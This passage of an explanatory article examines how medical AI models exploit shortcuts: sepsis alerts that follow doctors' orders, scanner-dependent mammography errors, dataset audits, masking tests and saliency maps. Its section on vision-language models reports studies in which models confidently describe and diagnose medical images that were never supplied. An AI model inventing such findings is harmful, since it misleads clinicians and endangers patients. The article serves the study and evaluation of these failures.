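| Health system | AUC before criteria | AUC before orders | Threshold to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before first order |
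|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the team stopped counting at the first order, which is good evidence that the new version does not depend mainly on those orders. The cut-off does not exclude earlier signs of concern, such as extra nursing checks or a routine blood test at an unusual hour, so the new version may still use them.

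The scores are not directly comparable with those from the earlier Michigan study, because the new study included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Many of them were probably easy to rule out. The old version also scored higher on these patients than in the Michigan study, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 before they met the criteria, but the new version still did better at every site.

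The team also had to leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site because these patients met the criteria before they had a blood count. Without one, the new version gives unreliable scores in the first hour.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Labels that depend on doctors

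Even the definition of a sepsis case depends on what doctors do. The new version of Epic's model is trained on Sepsis-3, a standard definition, and Wong and colleagues used the same definition to test it. They counted an infection as suspected only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counts as not having it, so an alert for that patient is scored as a false alarm and no alert is scored as a correct answer.

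The definition also affects what counts as an early warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before the official onset may therefore come four hours later than a doctor would want.

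A model in use can also influence its own test results. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility but found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version replaced the old one. That makes a large effect unlikely, although the old version had also been producing alerts.

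### Signs that a hospital can monitor

Hospitals can detect some problems without waiting for diagnoses. A screening service can track how often a program flags exams for each machine and software version, and compare that rate with the radiologists' recall rate over the same months. An unusually low rate deserves as much attention as a high one. With the single threshold, ProFound AI flagged 5.0% of the Philips exams and 23.5% of the Siemens exams, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine.

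Such checks are still needed after a good result on past images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography program caught more cancers than the first human reader in a test on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The researchers then ran it on new exams at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the program needed new thresholds.

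Staff may be able to find the cause of a shift before it affects any patient's result. British screening units regularly X-ray a phantom, a test object that stands in for a breast, to check their machines. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used these images to look for differences in settings and processing across the country. Because the phantom stays the same, any change in its image must come from the machine or from how staff used it.

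Differences between hospitals are harder to interpret. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC of Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. Some of that variation comes from the choice of cut-off, since Kamran and colleagues measured both 0.62 and 0.47 on the same hospital's patients. The second version did worst at the two systems that treated patients only at specialist centres. Wong and colleagues suggest that these centres have more complex patients and more sepsis that begins during the stay, which is harder to predict.

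Late alerts are a more specific sign that a model is following doctors rather than warning them. A hospital can identify them by comparing the time of each alert with that of the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Earlier research that Kamran and colleagues cite found that the first Epic model often reached its alert threshold only after a patient had received antibiotics or a lactate test. Lateness does not prove that the orders caused the alert, because the same fever may have prompted both. To find out, researchers would have to remove the order from the record and rerun the model.

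### Why many errors stay hidden

Missed cases are harder to detect than false alarms, because a false alarm leads to further tests that usually show it was false, while a missed case often leads to no further tests. Suppose eight of 1,000 women have breast cancer and a program alone decides whom to recall. If it flags six of the eight, the clinic will confirm six cancers and have no record of the other two. Those two will be found only if the women develop symptoms or return for their next screening, which in Britain is normally three years later.

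Researchers face the same delay. Tsue and colleagues generally required two years of follow-up before counting an exam as healthy. Blum and colleagues could include only cancers that appeared within a year of a clear result, because data on the second year were incomplete. A hospital that installed a new program today might have to wait years for a reliable estimate of how many cancers the program misses, and the machines' software could change in the meantime.

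Hidden stratification makes errors harder to detect. If a program scores one machine's images too high and another's too low, the overall recall rate can stay normal even though most of the missed cancers are in women examined on the second machine.

### Regulation and documented harm

Both commercial mammography programs had the CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with European rules, and ProFound AI was licensed for all three Swiss machines. Approval therefore did not guarantee that one threshold would work on all three.

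Regulators also set rules for products already in use. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. This helps only if someone recognises an incident, and a cancer that a program missed because of the scanner looks like any other missed cancer. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve planned changes to an AI device in advance. Such a plan covers changes to the program, but the Scottish upgrade changed another company's X-ray machines.

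Hospitals therefore have to do much of the checking. Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, and recommend such testing. Blum and colleagues want developers to disclose which machines produced their training images, and say that a screening programme should stop using an AI program on a particular machine if necessary.

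Few, if any, cases of a shortcut harming a patient have been documented. None of the mammography or sepsis studies described here traces a patient's injury or death to one. This is weak evidence of safety, because the mammography programs were reading past images or had no influence on care, and Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. To trace harm to a shortcut, investigators would have to find an individual error, show which cue caused it and establish that staff acted on the program's answer.

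The burden of false alarms is easier to measure. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff using Epic's new version would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

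## Testing the data: which cues are available, and what remains without the image

Hospitals noticed the shifts in breast screening and sepsis software only when they ran the finished programs on their own patients. Researchers can look for much of the evidence of a possible shortcut earlier, in the images and labels, without access to a model's weights.

### Auditing the data

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The method calculates two numbers for each attribute recorded with the data, such as the patient's age or the year of the image.

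Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the diagnosis is before the attribute is known, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The team corrects the result for chance, because an attribute with many categories can seem informative by accident. Calculating utility requires only the labels and the records.

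Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The team trains a network to predict the attribute, then calculates the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. They use cross-validation, so the prediction for each image comes from a network that did not train on it.

The disease can distort this second number. If one camera took most of the melanomas, a network could often identify the camera by recognising melanoma. The team therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and the benign images, so that the diagnosis can't help identify the camera.

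This correction is wrong when the label is a consequence of the data, as when doctors predict death from a patient's condition on admission. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated among patients in general. Splitting the data by outcome would create a false association, so here the team trains one network on all patients.

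G-AUDIT plots the two numbers against each other. The attributes to investigate first are those with high values on both.

### A small example

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. Camera A took half of the photographs and camera B took the rest. Half of the 1,000 also carry the archive's logo.

| Attribute | Malignant images | Benign images | Utility | Network's accuracy in detecting it | Detectability |
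|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.28 | 95% | 0.71 |
| Logo | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

If the camera is unknown, malignant and benign diagnoses are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Camera A's images are 80% malignant and camera B's are 80% benign, so knowing the camera reduces the entropy to 0.72 bits. The camera's utility is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, and a program that checked only the camera would have an AUC of 0.80.

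The logo is easier to detect, but an image with one is equally likely to have either diagnosis. Relying on the logo therefore would not improve a network's predictions during training.

### What the audit found

The team audited ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, for the task of separating malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
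| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the size of the image are the riskiest attributes because they can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from, though neither is a sign of cancer. The team had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the networks must have recovered the original size from traces left in the picture, perhaps its sharpness.

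As with the logo, a network can partly detect skin colour but gains nothing from it. A utility of zero means only that skin colour is not a shortcut to the diagnosis in this collection. A model could still do worse on dark skin if it had few examples of it to learn from.

A yes-or-no cue with a utility of only 0.05, present in half of the images of a balanced collection, would have an AUC of about 0.63 by itself.

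To show what such a cue could do, the team added an artificial one, such as a watermark, and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis in the training images. They tested the models first on images where the watermark followed the same pattern, then on images where it always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. For a watermark as informative as the year or image size, the AUC was about 0.2 lower on the second test. This drop is a rough upper limit for real cues, because a watermark is easier to detect and few hospitals would have the association completely reversed.

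The team also audited 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. For two of the three labelling tasks, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. That does not rule out unequal errors across race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

In 34,386 intensive care records labelled by whether the patient died, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the lack of a temperature reading. Drugs that raise blood pressure and ventilator use were also highly detectable. Ventilator use reflects a decision by staff, but it also indicates that the patient could not breathe adequately alone. The numbers can't show whether a model should use it, and the team says that deciding this takes medical expertise.

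### Attributes that nobody recorded

Some evidence suggests that the approach detects real problems. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version using hundreds of trained models and reported that it reliably identified almost imperceptible biasing artefacts.

But an audit covers only the attributes in the records. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* describes a model that predicted gender from photographs of eyes, mostly by detecting mascara. Few data sets record mascara use. Training a network to predict an implausible target, such as beer drinking, can reveal that unrecorded cues exist but does not identify them.

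Auditing attributes one at a time can also miss combinations. In the drawings of stars and moons described earlier, each shape appeared in its own pair of diagonally opposite corners. Neither horizontal nor vertical position alone helps predict the shape, so each attribute would have a utility of zero, even though the two together identify the shape every time.

Even so, auditing ordinary records could have exposed several of the problems in earlier cases. In the autism study, knowing whether an eye photograph came from the seven months of autism recruitment would have a utility of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1, if the controls' photographs were spread evenly over the archive. Anyone with the dates and diagnoses could have calculated the utility before training a network.

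### Hiding the disease

A cue-only test can detect cues that nobody recorded. Researchers hide the part of the image where the disease would appear and check whether a network can still predict the label. Tsue and colleagues did this by erasing the breast from mammograms and leaving only the view markers.

*Mask of Truth* applied the test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection. The team trained networks on whole images, on images with the lungs blacked out, and on images with everything except the lungs blacked out. They also trained a simple classifier on only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view.

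Networks trained on X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. The classifier that used only the three facts about the patient and the view, without images, scored 0.72 and 0.60. The rest of the X-ray therefore contained more information about the diagnosis than those three facts did.

That information isn't necessarily a shortcut. Fluid around the lung may extend beyond the rectangle, and an enlarged heart lies partly outside the lungs. Tubes, the patient's posture and signs of other illness may also remain visible. A score well above 0.5 shows that the model can make some predictions without the hidden region, but researchers still have to find out what it used instead.

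The remaining score also does not measure the share of performance that comes from cues. Suppose the lungs alone give an AUC of 0.85 and the background alone gives 0.80. If the two signals are independent, the bell-curve calculation used for hip fractures gives 0.91 for the whole image. Hiding the lungs then lowers the AUC by only 0.11, even though the lungs are the stronger signal.

### Retraining changes the question

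A network trained on images without lungs shows what the background could contribute. To learn what an existing network depends on, researchers have to leave it unchanged and hide the lungs only in the test images. *Mask of Truth* did this with networks trained on whole X-rays and found that they did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. For pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), some scores on the lung-only images were close to chance or below it.

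This result is worrying, but it may be partly due to the black areas, which those networks had never encountered. Tight masks can also remove useful evidence at the edge of the lung. The scores approached those for whole images only after the team had considerably widened the visible area.

*MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) trained networks on masked X-rays, so that masked images would not be unfamiliar to them. One kind of network had an average AUC of 0.794 on whole images and 0.792 with a loose mask that left a margin around the lungs. Tight masks lowered the scores. The lungs and a margin around them can therefore be enough to reach nearly the same score, although a network trained on whole images may still use the rest of the image.

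### When the mask gives the answer away

The outline of a mask can be a cue. Suppose a program blacks out exactly the area of the lungs. Fluid at the bottom of the chest can make the lung look shorter, and an enlarged heart can make the left lung look narrower. The black shape will then be shorter or narrower too, so a network can detect signs of disease from the outline even though every pixel of the lung is gone.

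*Mask of Truth* therefore also used rectangles, which hide the lungs' outline. A rectangle fitted to the lungs still reveals their height and width, so a fixed-size rectangle would be safer.

Their test on glaucoma suggests that outlines can matter. They used Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 eye photographs, and either hid or kept the optic disc, where doctors look for signs of the disease. They tested each network on the same kind of image it had trained on.

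| Visible part of the photograph | Mask follows the disc's outline | Mask is a rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 | 0.64 |

For comparison, the AUC on whole photographs was 0.68. In both rows, the AUC was 0.14 higher when the mask followed the outline than when it was a rectangle. Information leaking from the outline would explain this, but the collection is small and the rectangles also changed how much surrounding tissue was visible.

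Without the disc, these networks did little or no better than chance, as one would hope. The glaucoma network described earlier still scored about 0.88 with the disc hidden, so a cue-only result for one collection may not apply to another of the same disease.

### Answers about images that do not exist

Vision-language models take images and text and reply in text. A user might upload an X-ray and ask whether it shows a fracture. With these models, researchers can simply leave out the image.

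For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 medical and general categories, and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, a behavior the team calls a mirage.

GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that did not exist, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a missing brain scan. When both were asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

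The instructions had a large effect. When the team told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in such tests, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The ordinary chat versions produced mirages less often than the versions developers connect to their own software, unless the prompt also claimed there was an attachment.

In a separate experiment, Gemini 3 Pro gave 200 diagnoses for each of five kinds of medical image without receiving any images. The prompt falsely stated that one was attached. The diagnoses leaned towards disease, with heart attack and melanoma among the common ones. The result applies best to software that reports an attachment and then loses it.

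The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 judged the replies. It counted a reply as a mirage if the reply neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed doubt. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that both of its automated judges overestimated the mirage rate, based on a human check of a sample. GPT-5 may not have made the same errors, but Asadi and colleagues describe no similar check.

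A model that confidently describes a missing scan is dangerous, for example when an upload fails. But this behavior does not show that the model ignores scans it does receive.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) with and without the images. Without them, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and medical benchmarks were among the most affected.

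This measure exaggerates the problem because it does not subtract lucky guesses. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, random guessing scores about 50%. If a model scores 70% with images, guessing at random without them would still match 71% of that accuracy.

The table shows results for two medical benchmarks with five answer options per question, where random guessing would score 20%. The scores without images are calculated from the team's counts of correct answers.

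| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, after removing compromised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

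All the scores without images are well above 20%, so the text helps. The preprint says that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them, but on MicroVQA Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a different run than the preprint's main comparison. On both benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the three models with images and the worst without them.

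The last column shows the team's proposed remedy, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the models answered correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of the questions. Many would have been removed by chance, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be correct on 49% of the questions.

The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because all three models had answered them wrongly from the text alone. A model that gave the same answers with and without the image would score zero. The low scores in the last column therefore don't measure how well the models interpret images in general. The team recommends using them only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

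### How a question can reveal its answer

The cue in these tests is the text. For example, a question about the origin of a large mass reveals that there is a mass, and the answer options narrow the possibilities further. Some diseases are also more common than others, and the correct option may differ in style from the wrong ones.

Asadi and colleagues showed how strong such cues can be in ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from the set. On held-out questions, it beat every vision-language model in the comparison and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average.

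This is strong evidence of a flaw in the benchmark, so a high score on it doesn't prove that a model can read X-rays. It is much weaker evidence about the other models, which had not trained on those 100,000 examples and may not have learned the same patterns. The radiologists had not practised on those examples either.

Benchmark makers often look for such flaws by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse when asked to guess this way than when the team left out the image without mentioning it, so the usual check may miss some compromised questions. The team suspects that the model reasons differently in the two situations, but did not examine its internal workings.

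### Microsoft's stress tests

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests from Microsoft Research. The questions were associated with the medical journals JAMA and NEJM, and each combined a short case description with one or more images. Clinicians picked out 175 NEJM questions that they agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table gives accuracy with and without images for five of the six models.

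| Model | JAMA | NEJM | 175 questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% / 83% | 81% / 68% | 66% / 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% / 75% | 80% / 65% | 67% / 37% |
| o3 | 85% / 83% | 81% / 67% | 62% / 38% |
| o4-mini | 80% / 78% | 76% / 66% | 59% / 34% |
| GPT-4o | 70% / 69% | 67% / 37% | 46% / 3% |

The small drops on JAMA are not alarming, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks found that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text. A model that answered them that way may have been using the patient's symptoms, as a doctor would.

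The scores in the last column are harder to justify. Guessing gives 20%, so GPT-5's 38% is the score we would expect if it answered about 22% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed on the rest. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it usually refused to answer, which is the better response when the image is missing.

To find the cue, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to exactly 20%, the rate expected from guessing, so the original set of options must have helped it. But the test can't show whether GPT-5 inferred answers from the options or remembered them, because many of these questions are online. When the text asks little more than "What is the diagnosis?", a model could recognise a memorised question by its options.

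Both studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently. More recent work on smaller, open models has continued to find an effect of wording. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, measured how much each question raised the probability of the correct answer, compared with a neutral question and no image:

$$\text{PHI} = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{neutral question})$$

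For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, this number predicted with an AUC of 0.677 which questions in a radiology benchmark the model would answer correctly and confidently when it had the image. The association is moderate and may arise partly because some questions are easy with or without the image.

### Does the model use the text when it has the image?

Testing a model without the image can show that it is able to answer from the text, but not whether it does so when the image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point, and treats similar answers with and without an image as only indirect evidence that the model ignored the image. A model might reach the same correct answer from the text in one case and from the scan in the other.

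Supplying a different image is more informative. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a test in which the model InternVL3-38B was asked which structure a large mass came from. It answered "pituitary gland" whether it was given the relevant image, an unrelated one or a blank one, so the image apparently made no difference for that question.

Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as brittle reasoning. The result is also good evidence that the model was using the images. If it had ignored them, it would still have chosen the original answers 83% of the time and scored at most about 17% on the altered questions. The new image must therefore have changed its answer in at least a third of the questions. In some of the others, the unchanged case description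 may still have supported the original diagnosis, which might have made a doctor hesitate.

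## Testing a trained model: subgroups, edited images and saliency maps

Swapping the image in a question tests which cues a finished model uses, whereas a data audit can show only which cues were available to it. Researchers can run similar tests on models that classify images. The simplest test requires only the model's scores and a record of the suspected cue.

### Scoring each group separately

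In a subgroup test, the evaluator splits the test cases by the cue and calculates the AUC within each group. Suppose scanner A imaged eight diseased and two healthy patients, and scanner B imaged two diseased and eight healthy patients. The model scores every image from A higher than every image from B, but is only slightly better than chance at ranking diseased patients above healthy ones from the same scanner.

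| Diseased patient's scanner | Healthy patient's scanner | Pairs | Correctly ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 64 | 64 |
| A | A | 16 | 10 |
| B | B | 16 | 10 |
| B | A | 4 | 0 |
| All | All | 100 | 84 |

The overall AUC is 0.84, but within each scanner it is 10/16, or about 0.63.

The AUC within a group can also hide a problem, because it does not change if a model raises every score from one scanner by the same amount, so evaluators should also compare error rates. If the clinic's threshold lies between the two scanners' scores, the model in this example flags everyone on A and nobody on B. It is right about 16 of the 20 patients, but wrong about both healthy patients on A and both diseased patients on B.

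*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* describes a network trained to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, chosen so that nearly all the women had an effusion and nearly all the men did not. On test images where sex and effusion were unrelated, the network's accuracy was 66% overall but 26% in the worst of the four groups (women and men, with and without effusion).

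Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. With 10 diseased and 10 healthy patients in a group, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 1.00. Splitting patients by several cues at once soon produces groups this small, which is one reason to use a matched test set instead.

A performance gap between groups doesn't show what caused it, either. A model may do worse on older patients because it uses age as a shortcut, or because their disease looks different and the model had few examples to learn from.

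### Changing how strongly a model encodes a cue

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to separate these explanations. They train many versions of a model that encode a patient characteristic to different degrees, then check whether the pattern of errors changes with the strength of that encoding.

Their networks had a shared series of layers followed by two prediction layers, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. Both predictions adjusted the shared weights, $\theta$, during training:

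$$\Delta\theta \propto -\left(\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{age}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for each prediction, and $\nabla$ gives the direction in which it rises fastest. A positive $\lambda$ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, a negative $\lambda$ makes them encode it less strongly, and zero trains the network on the disease alone. The team trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 values of $\lambda$.

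They then froze the shared layers of every network and trained a new layer to predict age. The error was 11.9 years for ordinary effusion networks, compared with 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 for always guessing the average age. They also measured how much each network's share of effusions caught and share of false alarms varied with age. In ordinary networks for effusion and two other labels, these rates changed by roughly 11% to 22% per decade of life.

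If a network uses age as a shortcut, removing age information should make its errors more even. The team tested this on NIH chest X-rays, then repeated the test after selecting images to widen or remove the age gap between patients with and without an effusion. A negative correlation in the table means that networks worse at predicting age had more even errors.

| Training data | Average age gap | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
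|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | Yes |
| Gap widened | 11.2 years | −0.67 | Yes |
| Ages balanced | Close to zero | 0.12 | No |

The method therefore detected the shortcut that the team had deliberately strengthened, and found none where they had removed the incentive.

The experiment also confirms that encoding a characteristic is different from using it. Brown and colleagues compared networks with nearly the same age error, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The error rates of networks trained on balanced data changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life, compared with 47% for those trained on the data with the widened gap.

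Brown and colleagues tested whether a skin model used age as a shortcut for diagnosing acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other conditions. The model encoded age strongly, and its error rates for acne changed by up to 53% per decade of age. But changing how strongly the model encoded age did not significantly change this pattern. They conclude that the main cause was probably something other than an age shortcut, such as the disease looking different in some patients or less accurate labels.

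The contrast between "significant" and "not significant" makes that conclusion look more secure than it is. The correlation for acne was −0.18, hardly different from the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. The method tests whether an effect is present and does not measure how large it is.

The method also tests a training procedure rather than one finished model, so a hospital that has bought a program cannot apply it without the developer's help. Removing information about age from a network may also remove some information about the disease, and a network that performs worse overall may make errors that are spread more evenly across groups. The team excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8, which reduces but does not eliminate this problem.

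Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of a characteristic, such as age, that makes errors less even across groups without considerably improving performance. This definition suits age better than it suits a scanner, because age can be legitimate evidence of disease.

### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

Researchers can test a trained model directly by changing one feature of an image, as others did with ink on moles and markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Unlike ink on skin, a lung mass can't be added to a healthy patient for a second X-ray, so *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to draw one into the original image.

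RoentMod takes a real chest X-ray and a short description, such as "right upper lobe mass". It adds random noise to a compressed version of the X-ray, then removes the noise in steps, guided by the description. The part that removes the noise comes from RoentGen, a generator trained on X-rays and text from MIMIC-CXR. Adding more noise makes it easier for the generator to insert the disease, but preserves less of the patient's own anatomy.

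A radiologist and a trainee examined 800 edited X-rays without knowing what RoentMod had been told to add, and found 745 (93%) realistic. In the RoentMod preprint, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that this result might have been too optimistic because the set included no real X-rays. For the published version, they mixed edited and real X-rays, and the readers found 487 of the 504 edited ones (97%) realistic.

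Even this check was fairly lenient. The readers marked the diseases they saw and could comment on realism, and the team later converted those comments into a yes-or-no score. An unnatural image therefore counted as realistic if the reader did not comment on it.

For six conditions, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of RoentMod's images. The tool was less reliable with emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the team dropped both.

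### How the other predictions moved

The team started with X-rays that had no reported abnormality, edited in one of the six conditions, and ran four public models on the images before and after the edit. They converted each score to its percentile among that model's scores for the whole collection and reported the median change.

Adding one condition to an image raised the scores for other conditions in all four models. When RoentMod added a lung mass, the scores of Ark+, a foundation model, rose by 20 to 58 percentile points across the conditions. In ElixrB, another foundation model, the predictions of pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) changed most, by 58 to 75 points.

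A large jump in percentile can correspond to a small change in probability. Few patients have a hernia visible on a chest X-ray, for example, so most hernia scores are probably close to zero, and a tiny increase could lift an image past many others.

Some of these increases may also be reasonable. Pneumonia often causes an effusion, so an effusion in the image can justify a higher estimate for pneumonia. Cooke and colleagues call it a shortcut whenever a model uses one disease to predict another. The term fits better when adding oedema changes the score for a hernia, because the two have no obvious medical connection.

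### When the editor changes too much

An edited-image test works only if the editor changes nothing else that matters, but RoentMod often produced an enlarged heart when adding a different condition. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other added conditions.

If an edit unintentionally enlarges the heart in an image, a higher score for an enlarged heart is correct. The extra change can also lead investigators to blame the wrong cue. If they add a mass and the pneumonia score rises, the model may have responded to the larger heart and would have ignored the mass by itself.

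Using the median change gives some protection against unintended edits. If the editing unintentionally enlarges the heart in fewer than half of the images and a model responds only to that, the median change will stay close to zero. The median does not help with the oedema images, almost all of which had an enlarged heart, or with changes too subtle for the readers to notice.

The generator may also leave a trace in the images, as a scanner does. Both foundation models tended to predict oedema on edited images regardless of which disease RoentMod had added. They may have learned to associate oedema with any serious illness, but a slight haze left by the editing would have the same effect. A useful control would be to run the X-rays through the editor with a description of a normal chest and measure how much the scores change.

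### Training on the edited images

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new network on 65,315 real NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. The table compares its AUCs with those of a public network trained only on real NIH images. PadChest was an external test set for both networks.

| Condition | NIH, real images only | NIH, with synthetic images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with synthetic images |
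|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Oedema | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Effusion | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Hernia | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Mass | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The new network also reacted much less to unrelated diseases. This may not be why its AUCs were higher, because it was also trained on far more images. The generator that made those images was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the new network also benefited indirectly from a second hospital's data.

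The synthetic images introduced a new association. Each showed only one requested disease, and the new network tended to underestimate other diseases when one was present. This could matter in practice because many hospital patients have several conditions at once.

### What a saliency map measures

Editing an image requires a suspect. Saliency maps seem to avoid this requirement, because they mark whatever influenced the prediction. The basic version calculates, for each pixel $x_i$, how much the score $s$ would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

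$$\text{importance of pixel } i = \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Other methods average this quantity over noisy copies of the image, or add it up over small steps from a blank image to the real one. Instead of the pixels, Grad-CAM uses the last layer of the network that keeps the image's spatial layout, so its map is coarser.

The formula describes small changes to single pixels, so it does not show what would happen if a whole marker disappeared. A more basic doubt comes from studies, cited by Cooke and colleagues, in which maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Those maps must have reflected something about the images, such as strong edges, rather than what the network had learned.

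### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks after planting shortcuts in the training data. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background.

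They then confirmed that the networks had learned the cue by adding it to images of other classes. A faulty network switched its prediction to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time, while a sound network did so less than 10% of the time.

They scored each map of a tagged image by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. On this scale, two random pictures score close to 0 and two identical ones score 1. The table gives the average similarity for the basic method and for guided backpropagation, a variant that traces only positive signals back through the network.

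| Images | Method | Network that uses the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Basic | 0.65 | 0.56 |
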